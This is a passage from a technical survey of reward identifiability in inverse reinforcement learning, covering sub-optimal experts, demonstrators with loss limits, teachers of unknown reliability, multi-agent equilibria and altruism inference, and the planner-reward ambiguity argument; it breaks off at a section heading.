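*Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies an optimal expert together with several weaker agents. For each weaker agent i, the analyst knows an upper bound ξᵢ on its loss from every starting state. In the paper's smallest example, the expert takes action 1, the weaker agent takes action 2, and they behave identically afterwards. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for these actions, the expert's choice implies r₁ ≥ r₂, and the bound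 on the weaker agent's loss implies r₁ − r₂ ≤ ξ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a bound of 0.5 rules out a quarter of the reward pairs consistent with the expert's choice, and a bound of 0.1 rules out 81%.

The general result limits the cost of the actions that the expert never takes, which the expert's own behaviour leaves open. Let ζ(s,a) be the amount by which action a falls short of the best action in state s. Poiani and colleagues prove that a reward fits all the agents exactly when it fits the expert and also satisfies, for every weaker agent i and every starting state,

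E[ Σₜ γ^t ζ(sₜ,aₜ) | πᵢ ] ≤ ξᵢ.

The left-hand side is the agent's total loss, the discounted sum of the shortfalls of its actions. A bound on this loss therefore limits the shortfall of a mistake more tightly when the agent repeats it. In the two-state environment with γ = 0.9, suppose the expert moves from B to A and a weaker agent stays in B forever. The weaker agent makes the same mistake at every step, so its total loss is 10ζ. If that total is at most 1, staying in B can be at most 0.1 worse than moving.

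A weaker agent adds no information about the reward if it acts exactly like the expert, or if its loss limit is at least 1/(1−γ), the largest loss possible with rewards between 0 and 1. No weaker agent can reduce the ambiguity from potential shaping, because shaping doesn't change any of the losses.

Poiani and colleagues derive some limits on a weaker agent's loss from knowledge of why it falls short. For example, if the agent is optimal for the same reward but has discount factor γ′ instead of γ, its loss is at most 2|γ − γ′|/((1−γ)(1−γ′)). With γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.85, this gives 6.7, compared with a largest possible loss of 10. If γ′ is 0.8 or less, the formula gives at least 10 and so adds no information. Estimating the smaller feasible set is never easier than estimating the set from the expert alone, and it can take much more data if the weaker agents make some of their mistakes only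 rarely.

### When nobody is an expert

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the expert and keep only agents with known loss limits. They describe each demonstrator k by its occupancy d_k, the share of discounted time that it spends on each pair of a state and an action. Its average reward per step is then r·d_k. To fix the scale, they require rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all pairs. A reward r is feasible if there are numbers v(s) such that

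v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a)v(s′) for every state and action, and

(1−γ) Σ ρ(s)v(s) − r·d_k ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k,

where ρ is the distribution of starting states. The first condition ensures that v is at least as high as the best achievable value. The second ensures that each demonstrator comes within ε_k of it. Both are linear in r and v, so standard linear programming can search the set. The same v works for all the demonstrators because the best achievable value doesn't depend on who is acting.

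The feasible set for a group is the intersection of its members' sets, so another demonstrator can shrink it but never enlarge it. It shrinks exactly when some reward still in the set would make the newcomer lose more than its limit ε′. Kim and colleagues also give a sufficient condition that is easier to check:

ε′ < α/|Z|,

where Z is the set of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of time that the newcomer spends outside it. To see why, consider a reward that pays equally for every pair in Z and nothing elsewhere. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under it, so it is feasible, but the newcomer loses α/|Z|. If the earlier demonstrators visited 50 pairs and the newcomer spends 20% of its time elsewhere, a limit below 0.004 is enough. The number is so small because the rewards have to add up to 1.

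#### Two guarantees

A shrinking set may still be far from the right one. Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error by the gap, which is the most that the truly optimal policy loses under any reward still in the set. Their first guarantee bounds the gap by

‖d − d*‖₁ + ε,

where d* is the optimal policy's occupancy, d is the occupancy of any mixture of demonstrators, and ε is the average of their limits in the same proportions. The proof has two steps. Losses average in a mixture, so the mixture loses at most ε under any feasible reward. Since no reward exceeds 1, replacing the mixture by the optimal policy changes the value by at most ‖d − d*‖₁.

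The second guarantee is meant for groups in which no demonstrator behaves like the optimal policy. To exclude a wrong reward r̃, under which the optimal policy loses more than δ, the guarantee requires a demonstrator k and a reward r′ under which the optimal policy loses nothing. Demonstrator k's loss under r′ must be within δ of its limit ε_k, and the optimal policy's lead over k must be larger under r̃ than under r′. Under r̃, k then trails the optimal policy by more than ε_k − δ, and the optimal policy trails the best policy by more than δ. Demonstrator k's loss under r̃ therefore exceeds ε_k, which rules out r̃. If every wrong reward can be excluded this way, the gap is at most δ.

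That condition is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose a reward is positive for only one action, which the optimal policy never takes. The optimal policy gets zero under this reward and can't outperform any demonstrator, so no demonstrator excludes the reward in this way. Blending it with a constant reward, until the most that any policy can lose equals the smallest loss limit in the group, gives a reward that every demonstrator satisfies. The optimal policy loses that full amount under the blended reward. The gap therefore can't fall below the smallest loss limit, however many demonstrators there are and however well their skills complement each other, so a small gap requires at least one demonstrator who is guaranteed to be nearly optimal. The exception is an environment where no policy can take such an action often enough for the loss to reach that limit.

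One clear advantage of limits over fitting a model of behaviour is that bad demonstrators can't outweigh a good one, however many there are. Suppose one demonstrator takes the better of two actions 99% of the time and has a limit of 0.01, while ten others always take the worse action and have a limit of 1. The first demonstrator's limit alone implies that the worse action's reward is at most about 0.01 higher than the better action's. By contrast, maximum-entropy IRL with a temperature of 1 for everyone puts all the reward on the worse action. Kim and colleagues prove that enough bad demonstrators can always cause this, even if the analyst assigns them a higher temperature. The model is false for these demonstrators, since no positive temperature describes someone who always picks the worse action. Methods that learn from rankings of demonstrators can also fail. In another example from Kim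 and colleagues, every ranking is correct, but the fitted reward is entirely on the wrong action.

#### Portals and arithmetic

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that offer shortcuts to the goal. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the one before, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew a single portal, different from everyone else's, and ignored the rest. Every demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories and had a loss limit of 0.1. From the feasible set, the method selected the reward that most favoured the average demonstrator over a poor baseline policy. The table shows how much the truly optimal policy loses under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps:

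| Demonstrators | Feasible set, 1 demonstrator | Feasible set, 20 demonstrators | Maximum entropy, 1 demonstrator | Maximum entropy, 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each demonstrator uses only one portal, maximum entropy hardly improves, because 19 of the 20 demonstrators walk past any given portal. The feasible-set method combines what the specialists know. Part of its success must come from the rule that selects a reward, however, because with limits of 0.1 the set still contains rewards under which the optimal policy loses 0.1, and both final scores are well below that. The measure is also lenient towards constant rewards, which would score a perfect 0, although the selection rule avoids them.

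The second test used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. After training, the researchers measured how often the model scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. With the feasible-set method, it did so 70.2% of the time on average, rising from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five. With maximum entropy, the figure was 32.3%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The comparison isn't quite even, because the feasible-set method also received a baseline answer with every tool name missing, as an example of a bad answer.

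#### Limits that are too tight

Both theories take the loss limits as given. A limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward, while one that is too loose excludes little. If the instructor had promised a loss of at most 0.5 for a learner who really loses 0.8, the analyst would have ruled out Ann's weights along with Ben's. The tighter the limit, the smaller the loss the analyst must attribute to the learner's mistake. At a limit of zero, only weights that make the two lanes equally good would remain.

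The error may also go unnoticed, because contradictory limits don't rule out every reward. A constant reward always satisfies them, since no agent can lose anything under it. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. That requires an independent way to recognise good performance, which is part of what the analyst was hoping to learn.

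### Teachers with a rationality parameter

The probabilistic alternative replaces the loss limit with a model of how often each agent makes mistakes. Researchers have developed it mostly for teachers who compare two options, such as two routes or two answers from a chatbot. A teacher with rationality parameter β prefers option i to option j with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(i) − R(j)))).

The parameter β is the inverse of the temperature λ, so a teacher with β = 0 answers at random.

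In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) let a learner that knows each teacher's β choose which teacher to ask. They found that a less rational teacher is often more informative than the most rational one. This is because, as with entropy-regularised agents, how often a teacher makes mistakes shows how much better one option is than another, which a perfect teacher's answers can't show.

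On the dry road, a teacher with Ann's weights and β = 10 would recommend the fast lane 69% of the time, and the analyst could calculate the difference in reward between the lanes from that percentage. With β = 1,000, the analyst would learn only which lane is better. With β = 0.1, the teacher would be too erratic, recommending the fast lane 50.2% of the time, and the analyst would need a very large number of answers to distinguish that from a coin toss. Once the analyst roughly knows the difference, each answer refines the estimate most if the teacher recommends the better lane about 92% of the time.

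More rational teachers are better to learn from at the start, when the learner doesn't yet know which option is preferable. Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 teachers, with rationality β between 0 and 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. Their algorithm asked highly rational teachers first and moved to less rational ones as it became more certain. It learned the weights more accurately than methods that always asked the most rational teacher or chose one at random. They also prove that the learner's beliefs converge to the true weights if the questions are random and the values of β are positive and finite.

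*Human irrationality* (2021) extends the point beyond random mistakes. It proves that some kinds of irrational behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative about the reward than rational behaviour, provided the learner models the irrationality correctly. For example, a short-sighted person may act differently under different rewards when a rational person would act the same way under all of them.

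Barnett and colleagues assume that the learner knows every β and that the teachers have no systematic biases. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) call the first assumption unrealistic and estimate β from the teachers' comparisons. They also point to three projects that trained language models on human feedback as if it all came from one teacher, even though annotators and researchers disagreed in 23% to 37% of cases.

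### Teachers of unknown reliability

If the learner has to estimate the teachers' reliability and the reward together, even the sign of the reward can become ambiguous. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) let the reliability β range from −1 to 1, with a negative value describing someone who tends to prefer the worse option. The probability of an answer depends only on the product β(R(i) − R(j)), so it stays the same if every β and every reward changes sign. The rewards' zero point and scale can't be determined from the answers either, and the scale is ambiguous for the same reason as with an unknown temperature. Shejole and colleagues set the zero point by centring the rewards and the scale by fixing their average size.

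Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, work out what we could learn from unlimited comparisons. Suppose one teacher prefers A to B with log-odds of 1, and another has log-odds of −0.5 for the same pair. The reward difference is the same for both, so the second teacher's β must be −0.5 times the first's. If the teachers share no pairs, we may not be able to determine even this ratio.

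Their theorem requires two kinds of connection. The comparisons must link all the options, directly or through a chain, and pairs that two teachers both judged, with unequal rewards, must link all the teachers whose β isn't zero. For each teacher, the products fix the reward differences up to a factor. A shared pair forces two teachers to have the same factor, and the chains extend it to everyone. If R and β₁, β₂, … fit the data, the only other solutions are then

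R′ = aR + b and β′ₖ = βₖ/a, with a ≠ 0.

Setting the largest β to 1 in absolute value leaves only a = 1 and a = −1. The second solution reverses the sign of every reward and swaps which teachers count as reliable and which as contrary. It fits the data equally well, but an agent trained on it would pursue the opposite of what people want.

More comparisons from the same teachers can't determine the sign. Hosseini and colleagues determine it by assuming that reliable teachers outnumber contrary ones. Their algorithm starts with equal trust in every teacher and a reward of zero, so the majority determines the direction of the first step, and later steps reinforce that direction. The algorithm always found the right sign in 200 simulations with three reliable teachers and one contrary teacher, but never did with one reliable teacher and three contrary ones. When it started from a large random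 reward instead, it found the right sign only 36% of the time with three reliable teachers and one contrary teacher.

When most teachers are reliable, a consistently contrary teacher is useful because the learner can reverse that teacher's answers. In a walking task with 500 comparisons from five teachers, replacing one who answered at random with a contrary one raised the final reward from 263 to 533, although the advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. The teachers in these tests never judged the same pairs, and only the shared reward model connected their answers, so the theorem doesn't cover these tests.

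An outside anchor would remove the need to trust the majority. One comparison with a known answer, or one teacher known to be reliable, fixes the sign. Hosseini and colleagues leave such anchors to future work. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses anchors for a related problem where each response has an average reward and a spread. Comparisons alone do not determine the zero point or common scale of these numbers, but judging single responses against two fixed thresholds determines both.

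All this assumes that a teacher's reliability stays the same from one question to the next. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) lets a person's attention vary between comparisons and gives each pair a default answer that the person leans towards when not paying attention. Without restrictions on the defaults, any reward can fit the data, because a suitable default can make up the difference between the observed log-odds and those the reward implies. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison its own reliability and identifies the reward through another majority rule, the assumption that most comparisons are reliable.

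The assumption of a shared reward matters most for the contrary teachers, because someone who wants the opposite of what the others want gives the same answers as someone who wants the same thing but answers backwards. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing the answers of people who persistently disagree could override legitimate minority values.

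## Agents that respond to one another

So far, the drivers and teachers have acted independently. When agents share an environment, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. If Ann slows down whenever a lorry wants to merge, she may care about safety, or she may want to get ahead but expect the lorry driver not to give way. An analyst who watches them both sees an equilibrium, in which each policy is a response to the other, instead of two separate optima.

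A Markov game is an MDP in which several agents act at once and each has its own reward. The transitions depend on all the agents' actions, and each reward may too. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, such that no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

### What one equilibrium leaves open

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the agents' rewards feasible if the observed policies are a Nash equilibrium under them:

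Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(s; π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i, state s and alternative policy π′ᵢ,

where π₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' policies. If these stay fixed, agent i faces an ordinary MDP, so each agent's inequalities are the same as in single-agent IRL. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this to split the problem into one IRL problem per agent.

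The inequalities only involve what the other agents actually do. Suppose that two agents have five actions each and that both always take the same action in a certain state. Each agent then has 25 rewards in that state, one for every pair of actions, and 20 of them belong to actions that the other agent never takes. Those 20 can have any value. (An explicit formula in the February 2025 version of Freihaut and Ramponi's paper mistakenly fixes them too, which contradicts the paper's own example.)

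That example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare, and catching a stag takes both of them. Suppose the analyst sees both hunters choose stag every time. This is an equilibrium in all three of the following games, where each cell gives the first hunter's reward and then the second's:

| Game | Both stag | First stag, second hare | First hare, second stag | Both hare |
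|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Competitive | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Anti-coordination | 2, 2 | −1, 2 | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the cooperative game the hunters' interests are identical, and in the competitive one each hunter's gain is the other's loss. The observed behaviour requires only that neither hunter would do better by being the only one to switch to hunting hare.

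Choosing the wrong one of these games can lead to bad policies. In the anti-coordination game, the first hunter choosing stag and the second choosing hare is also an equilibrium. If the true game is the cooperative one, two agents trained on the anti-coordination rewards may settle on this equilibrium and earn nothing, although the second could earn 3 by switching to stag. Freihaut and Ramponi use the term "Nash imitation gap" for the most that any agent could gain by deviating. They prove that this gap can be of order 1/(1−γ), even if the analyst knows the observed equilibrium exactly and avoids constant rewards. In their construction, the first joint choice determines the rewards at every later step.

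Seeing more equilibria of the same game would help identify the reward. In the cooperative game, both hunters choosing hare is also an equilibrium. An analyst who saw that equilibrium too could rule out the other two games, because in both of them a hunter whose partner chooses hare does better with stag. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore also define a smaller feasible set, which contains only the rewards that make every equilibrium of the true game an equilibrium. They acknowledge that this set is hard to use, since computing even one Nash equilibrium is intractable in general.

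#### Rare actions

The feasible set is also hard to estimate from a finite record, because it can depend on actions too rare to appear there. A player who mixes two actions in an exact Nash equilibrium must be indifferent between them. If the second hunter always chooses stag and the first chooses hare once in 1,000 hunts, stag and hare must give the first hunter the same reward. If the first hunter never chooses hare, the reward for stag can be higher by any amount. It takes about 3,000 hunts to have a 95% chance of seeing the rare choice at least once, and an even rarer choice would take longer.

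Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, turn this into an impossibility result: without further assumptions, no number of observations is enough to learn the feasible set of an exact equilibrium reliably in every game. If every action that a player uses has at least probability p, the number of observations required in the worst case is of order

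log(1/δ)/log(1/(1−p)) + (n + log(1/δ))/ε²,

where n is the number of actions, ε the permitted error in the payoffs and δ the permitted probability of failure. The first term is the cost of finding out which actions the players use, and the second is the cost of estimating how often they use them. Alternatively, the analyst can assume that each player comes within α of its best possible payoff. The feasible set then changes less abruptly, but the number of observations still grows in proportion to 1/α as α shrinks.

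### Entropy-regularised equilibrium

In an entropy-regularised game, each agent follows the usual entropy-regularised choice rule, with Q averaged over what the others do. With two agents whose policies are μ and ν, the first agent's policy is

μ(a|s) ∝ exp( Σ_b ν(b|s) Q(s,a,b)/λ ),

and the same rule with the roles exchanged gives ν. Economists call a pair of policies that satisfies both conditions a quantal response equilibrium.

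Freihaut and Ramponi use this model because it is supposed to have only one equilibrium. It does if the temperature λ is high enough, because each agent then responds only weakly to the other. In the cooperative game with λ above 1, a change of one percentage point in one hunter's behaviour moves the other's by less than one point, so there can be only one equilibrium. At λ = 1, both choose stag 94% of the time. But when λ is below about 0.28, this game has more than one equilibrium. At λ = 0.25, it has three in which the hunters behave alike, choosing stag about 3%, 13% or almost 100% of the time.

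The equation that identifies rewards doesn't depend on uniqueness, since it holds at whichever equilibrium the analyst observes:

Σ_b ν(b|s) R(s,a,b) = λ log μ(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ_b ν(b|s) Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a,b)V(s′).

The right-hand side is the formula for a single entropy-regularised agent. The left-hand side is the agent's reward averaged over the other agent's actions. An agent has |S||A||B| separate rewards, where |B| is the number of the other agent's actions, but its policy has only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers. The average can be identified only up to potential shaping, and the data do not determine how it divides among the other agent's actions.

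In the stag hunt, let x be the advantage of stag over hare when the other hunter chooses stag, and y the same advantage when the other chooses hare. At λ = 1, the log-odds of 2.76 give one equation,

0.94x + 0.06y = 2.76.

The true values in the cooperative game are x = 3 and y = −1, but x = y = 2.76 fits just as well. Multiplying all the rewards in the competitive game by 2.76 gives those values. Both hunters also choose stag 94% of the time in the rescaled game, so an analyst who knows an entropy-regularised equilibrium exactly still can't tell whether the hunters are partners or rivals.

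Changing a hunter's opponent can distinguish the cooperative game from the competitive one. Against an opponent who chooses by tossing a coin, a hunter would choose stag 73% of the time in the cooperative game and still 94% in the competitive game. Freihaut and Ramponi point out that a new opponent can replace the second environment that single-agent identification requires, because it changes the transitions that an agent faces. Their theorem shows that the average reward can be identified up to a constant if it is the same against both opponents. The cooperative game doesn't meet this condition, because the average reward for stag falls from 2.8 to 1.5 when the opponent chooses by coin toss.

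In Freihaut and Ramponi's simulations of simple games, rewards inferred from entropy-regularised equilibria created no new pure equilibria and correlated more closely with the true rewards than those inferred from Nash equilibria did. The competitive game has no new pure equilibria either, since its only equilibrium is for both hunters to choose stag.

#### How much data the feasible set requires

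To estimate the feasible set well enough that the imitation gap in the regularised game is at most ε, Freihaut and Ramponi prove that a number of samples of order

γ² R_max² |S||A||B| / ((1−γ)⁴ ε² Δ⁴)

is sufficient, up to logarithmic factors. R_max is the largest possible reward and Δ is the lowest probability that either agent gives to any action. The bound assumes a simulator in which the analyst can try any joint action in any state.

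The factor Δ⁴ appears because recovering the reward for a particular action of the other agent means dividing by the probability of that action. For the hunters who choose hare 6% of the time, 1/Δ⁴ is about 80,000, compared with 16 if they chose both animals equally often. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents: ten agents with five actions each have almost 10 million.

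#### Restrictions on the game

When the game is known to be zero-sum, both players' policies give information about the same reward. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) studies such games under the assumption that a limited set of parameters determines the Q-functions, and proves that the reward is unique exactly when a rank condition holds. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) also estimates the temperature, but it must fix the length of the parameter vector in advance, because otherwise the usual ambiguity of scale remains.

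Freihaut and Ramponi consider rewards that are the sum of two parts, one depending on the agent's own action and one on the other agent's. This excludes the cooperative hunt, where the advantage of hunting stag depends on what the other hunter does. With such a reward, the part that depends on the other agent's action averages to a single number in each state, whatever the agent itself does. They conclude that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if the other agent's policy stays the same in two sufficiently different environments. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because their equations determine only the sum of the agent's own part and that unknown number.

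### Separating an agent's own reward from its concern for others

An unknown number in each state also makes it hard to tell a selfish agent from a generous or spiteful one. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that agent i in a group of n maximises

Rᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + κᵢ/(n−1) · Σ_{k≠i} r_k(s, a_k),

where rᵢ is the agent's own reward and κᵢ is its level of altruism, an idea they take from the psychologist Jack Sawyer's altruism scale of 1966. An agent with κ = 0 is selfish, one with κ = 1 values the others' average reward as much as its own, and one with κ = −1 wants to harm them just as much. If everyone in the group has κ = −1, the game is zero-sum, and if everyone has κ = n − 1, all the agents want the same thing.

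#### Why one group isn't enough

Suppose that Ann and Ben often go out together, and that Ann's behaviour with Ben shows that she values being at the beach 1 more than being in the city. Ben himself likes the beach better by 2. At least three explanations fit:

| Ann's own preference for the beach | Ann's altruism κ | With Ben (+2 for the beach) | With Cara (+2 for the city) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
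| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 5 |

Ann may like the beach herself, go there for Ben's sake, or love it so much that she puts up with Ben enjoying it too.

The general argument uses the equilibrium equation. Villin and Dimitrakakis show in their proofs that once the analyst averages over the other agents' policies, the altruism term depends on the state but not on agent i's own action. The analyst can therefore include this term in agent i's own reward. Doing so changes the average reward that the other agents care about, but the analyst can adjust those agents' own rewards too. With two agents, for any pair of altruism levels whose product isn't 1, some pair of own rewards reproduces both agents' behaviour exactly.

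#### Why several groups can be

The last column of the table shows what happens when Cara replaces Ben. Selfish Ann still prefers the beach by 1, generous Ann now prefers the city, and spiteful Ann likes the beach even more because Cara doesn't like it. Ben and Cara must like different places and behave differently enough for the analyst to compare the value of one place with that of another, but they can be equally altruistic.

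The analyst doesn't know what Ben and Cara like, so they must also appear in more than one group. With n + 1 agents, three groups of n are enough for everyone to appear at least twice. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if every agent's two groups pass the rank test for separate environments, the analyst can identify altruism exactly and the agents' own rewards up to a constant. The test applies to the transitions that an agent faces given its partners' behaviour. The theorem covers entropy-regularised agents with a known temperature who know one another's rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone.

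The proof also requires the partners' average rewards to vary between states, a condition the theorem doesn't list. A game with one state always passes the rank test, but concern for others adds the same amount to all of an agent's actions and so never affects its choice.

#### Experiments with simulated groups

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested two Bayesian methods. The first computes the equilibrium for each candidate set of rewards and checks how well that equilibrium explains the recorded actions. The second infers the agents' policies first, then gives more weight to rewards under which each policy is close to an entropy-regularised response to the others. The second method computes no equilibria and took about 6 minutes per game, compared with 103 for the first.

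The main test used random games with three players, 512 states and five actions, and a pool of four agents whose altruism ranged from −5 to 5. All methods received 200 trajectories, either from one group or divided among the four possible groups. The table gives the error in the inferred altruism, on a scale where random guessing scores 1:

| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Policies first, then rewards | 0.024 | 0.352 |
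| Fitting equilibria | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Multi-agent marginal Q-learning | – | 0.855 |
| Multi-agent adversarial IRL | – | 3.313 |

The last two are earlier methods, which the researchers adapted to the altruism model but not to data from several groups. Using four groups also reduced the policy-first method's error in the agents' own rewards by a factor of about seven.

The score of 0.059 from one group looks too good, since behaviour in one group can't reveal altruism. The prior probably explains it. It restricted own rewards to values between 0 and 1 and favoured some of those values over others, which made large adjustments to own rewards implausible. In a separate test, a nearly uniform prior over rewards made the estimates of own rewards no better than random guessing.

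#### The kitchen

The second experiment used a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which players cook and deliver soup together. Three simulated chefs worked two at a time. One got a reward for delivering soup, another for cooking it and the third for both. All were selfish or slightly spiteful, with altruism between −0.25 and 0. After learning from 1,000 trajectories, each method had to produce an AI partner that would replace one chef and show any chosen level of altruism, from −8 to 8, towards the remaining chef, who acted selfishly.

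| Method | Error in altruism | Error in own rewards | Error in the remaining chef's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies first, three pairs of chefs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Policies first, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| Marginal Q-learning, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Copying the chefs' behaviour | – | – | 0.548 |

The last column compares how well the remaining chef did with the AI partner and with an ideal partner that knew the true rewards. When the AI partner had data from all three pairs, the chef did almost as well with it as with the ideal partner across the whole range of altruism, although the data included no generous chefs.

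When the researchers raised the intended altruism of the partner based on marginal Q-learning, the remaining chef did no better and sometimes did worse. A mistake about motives can cause this. If a chef blocks the cooking pot out of spite, data from one pair may fit equally well with a chef who likes the pot to be blocked. A partner that assumes the second motive and tries to please the chef will help block the pot, and more altruism will make it try harder.

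The lack of data from other pairs can't be the whole explanation, because the policy-first method also learned from one pair in one of its tests, and its partner still became more helpful as its altruism rose. The simulated chefs also fitted the model unusually well, since they knew one another's rewards from the start. Real colleagues learn what the others want as they work together, which changes their behaviour.

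## Inferring human values when the decision rule is unknown

An analyst who studies the simulated chefs knows how a chef turns a reward into actions. All the positive results on identifying rewards depend on some knowledge of this kind, such as a choice rule or a limit on the agent's losses. Nobody has such knowledge about people, who misjudge risks, put off unpleasant tasks and give in to temptation in regular patterns that random noise doesn't describe. An analyst who has to infer both the decision rule and the reward from behaviour can't identify either.

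### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the decision rule a planner. A planner p takes any reward function R and returns a policy, so it contains all of a person's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the analyst knows π exactly for every situation, so the problem is not caused by a shortage of data.

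Every possible reward belongs to some compatible pair. To prove this, take any R and choose the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. That planner may look like a trick, but others cause the same trouble. Ann takes the fast lane when the road is dry and the slow lane when it is wet, and all of these pairs explain her driving:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best lane | Ann's weights, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
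| Chooses the worst lane | The opposite weights, (−0.6, −0.2, −0.2) |
| Drives like this whatever the reward | Zero |
| Maximises immediate reward | 1 for the lane she takes, 0 for the other |
| Minimises immediate reward | −1 for the lane she takes, 0 for the other |

The second row describes someone who wants to be slow, uncomfortable and unsafe, and always fails. Every pair of a planner p and a reward R has a reversed counterpart like this. Let −p be the planner that treats each reward as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) produce the same behaviour.

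The choice of lane on a wet road distinguishes Ann from Ben, but no road can distinguish the first two rows of the table, because both predict the same lane on every road. When the teachers' reliability was unknown, the sign was ambiguous in a similar way, and the analyst could resolve the ambiguity by trusting the majority. That doesn't work here, because the sign can be reversed for everyone at once.

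A system that acts for Ann without knowing which pair is right can't avoid the risk of a large loss. Write loss(π, R) for the best value possible under R minus the value of π. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, which holds for every policy π if any reward is possible:

max_R loss(π, R) ≥ ½ max_{π′,R} loss(π′, R).

This follows because a policy's loss under R plus its loss under −R always equals the gap between the highest and lowest values under R, so one of the two losses must be at least half the gap. On the dry road, the gap between Ann's lanes is 0.8. A car that takes each lane half the time loses 0.4 under both R and −R, and any other mixture loses more than 0.4 under one of them.

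Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. It also has a Bayesian form. The probability of the behaviour given a reward is

P(π|R) = Σ_p P(π|R,p) P(p),

and the analyst can't compute it without first deciding how probable each planner is.

### Whether simplicity picks out the right pair

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue in four steps that this preference doesn't help:

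1. Any compatible pair gives the policy when we apply p to R. The shortest program for the policy is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair.
2. A short program can turn the policy into each of the last three pairs in the table. These degenerate pairs are therefore also close to the minimum length.
3. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two negations, so the two pairs have almost the same length.
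4. The intended pair, which matches our own judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, is well above the minimum length.

The first three steps hold in any reasonable programming language. Here, "slightly" means by a fixed number of bits. The fourth step is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann say.

The argument depends heavily on this conjecture, because steps 1 and 2 show only that the degenerate pairs can't be much longer than the intended pair. They could still be longer, and the usual simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for every extra bit. If the intended pair were the shortest and a degenerate pair were 20 bits longer, the degenerate pair would be about a million times less probable.

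The evidence for the conjecture is weak. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the intended pair must contain a great deal of detail, such as why a given bias affects what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine. But human behaviour is itself very complicated, and the conjecture depends on whether some other program produces it more briefly. They also argue that the intended pair contains information that the policy lacks, because it classifies some choices as mistakes. This extra information need not make the pair longer than the alternatives. The laws of physics and the starting conditions of the universe also imply what would have happened if something had gone differently, which no record of events contains, and they may still be the shortest description of the record. Finally, they note that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of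 years and haven't found one. This is some evidence that the search is hard, but little evidence about which program is shortest.

The conjecture may still be true. A brain has many interacting parts, and the shortest program for a person's behaviour may not divide into a planner and a reward. But Armstrong and Mindermann have not proved their conclusion that a simplicity prior would favour the degenerate pairs.

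Step 3 doesn't depend on the conjecture. If two negations add four bits to the description of the reversed pair, the intended pair is 16 times as likely under the prior, and observing the person can't improve those odds. In a language built around minimising instead of maximising, the reversed pair could have the shorter description.

Other measures of simplicity don't fix the problem. A penalty on running time doesn't rule out the planner that ignores the reward, since it runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex rules out the pairs in the table, but Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build new degenerate pairs that use one trick in half of all situations and another in the rest.

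### Which wrong models still give a usable reward

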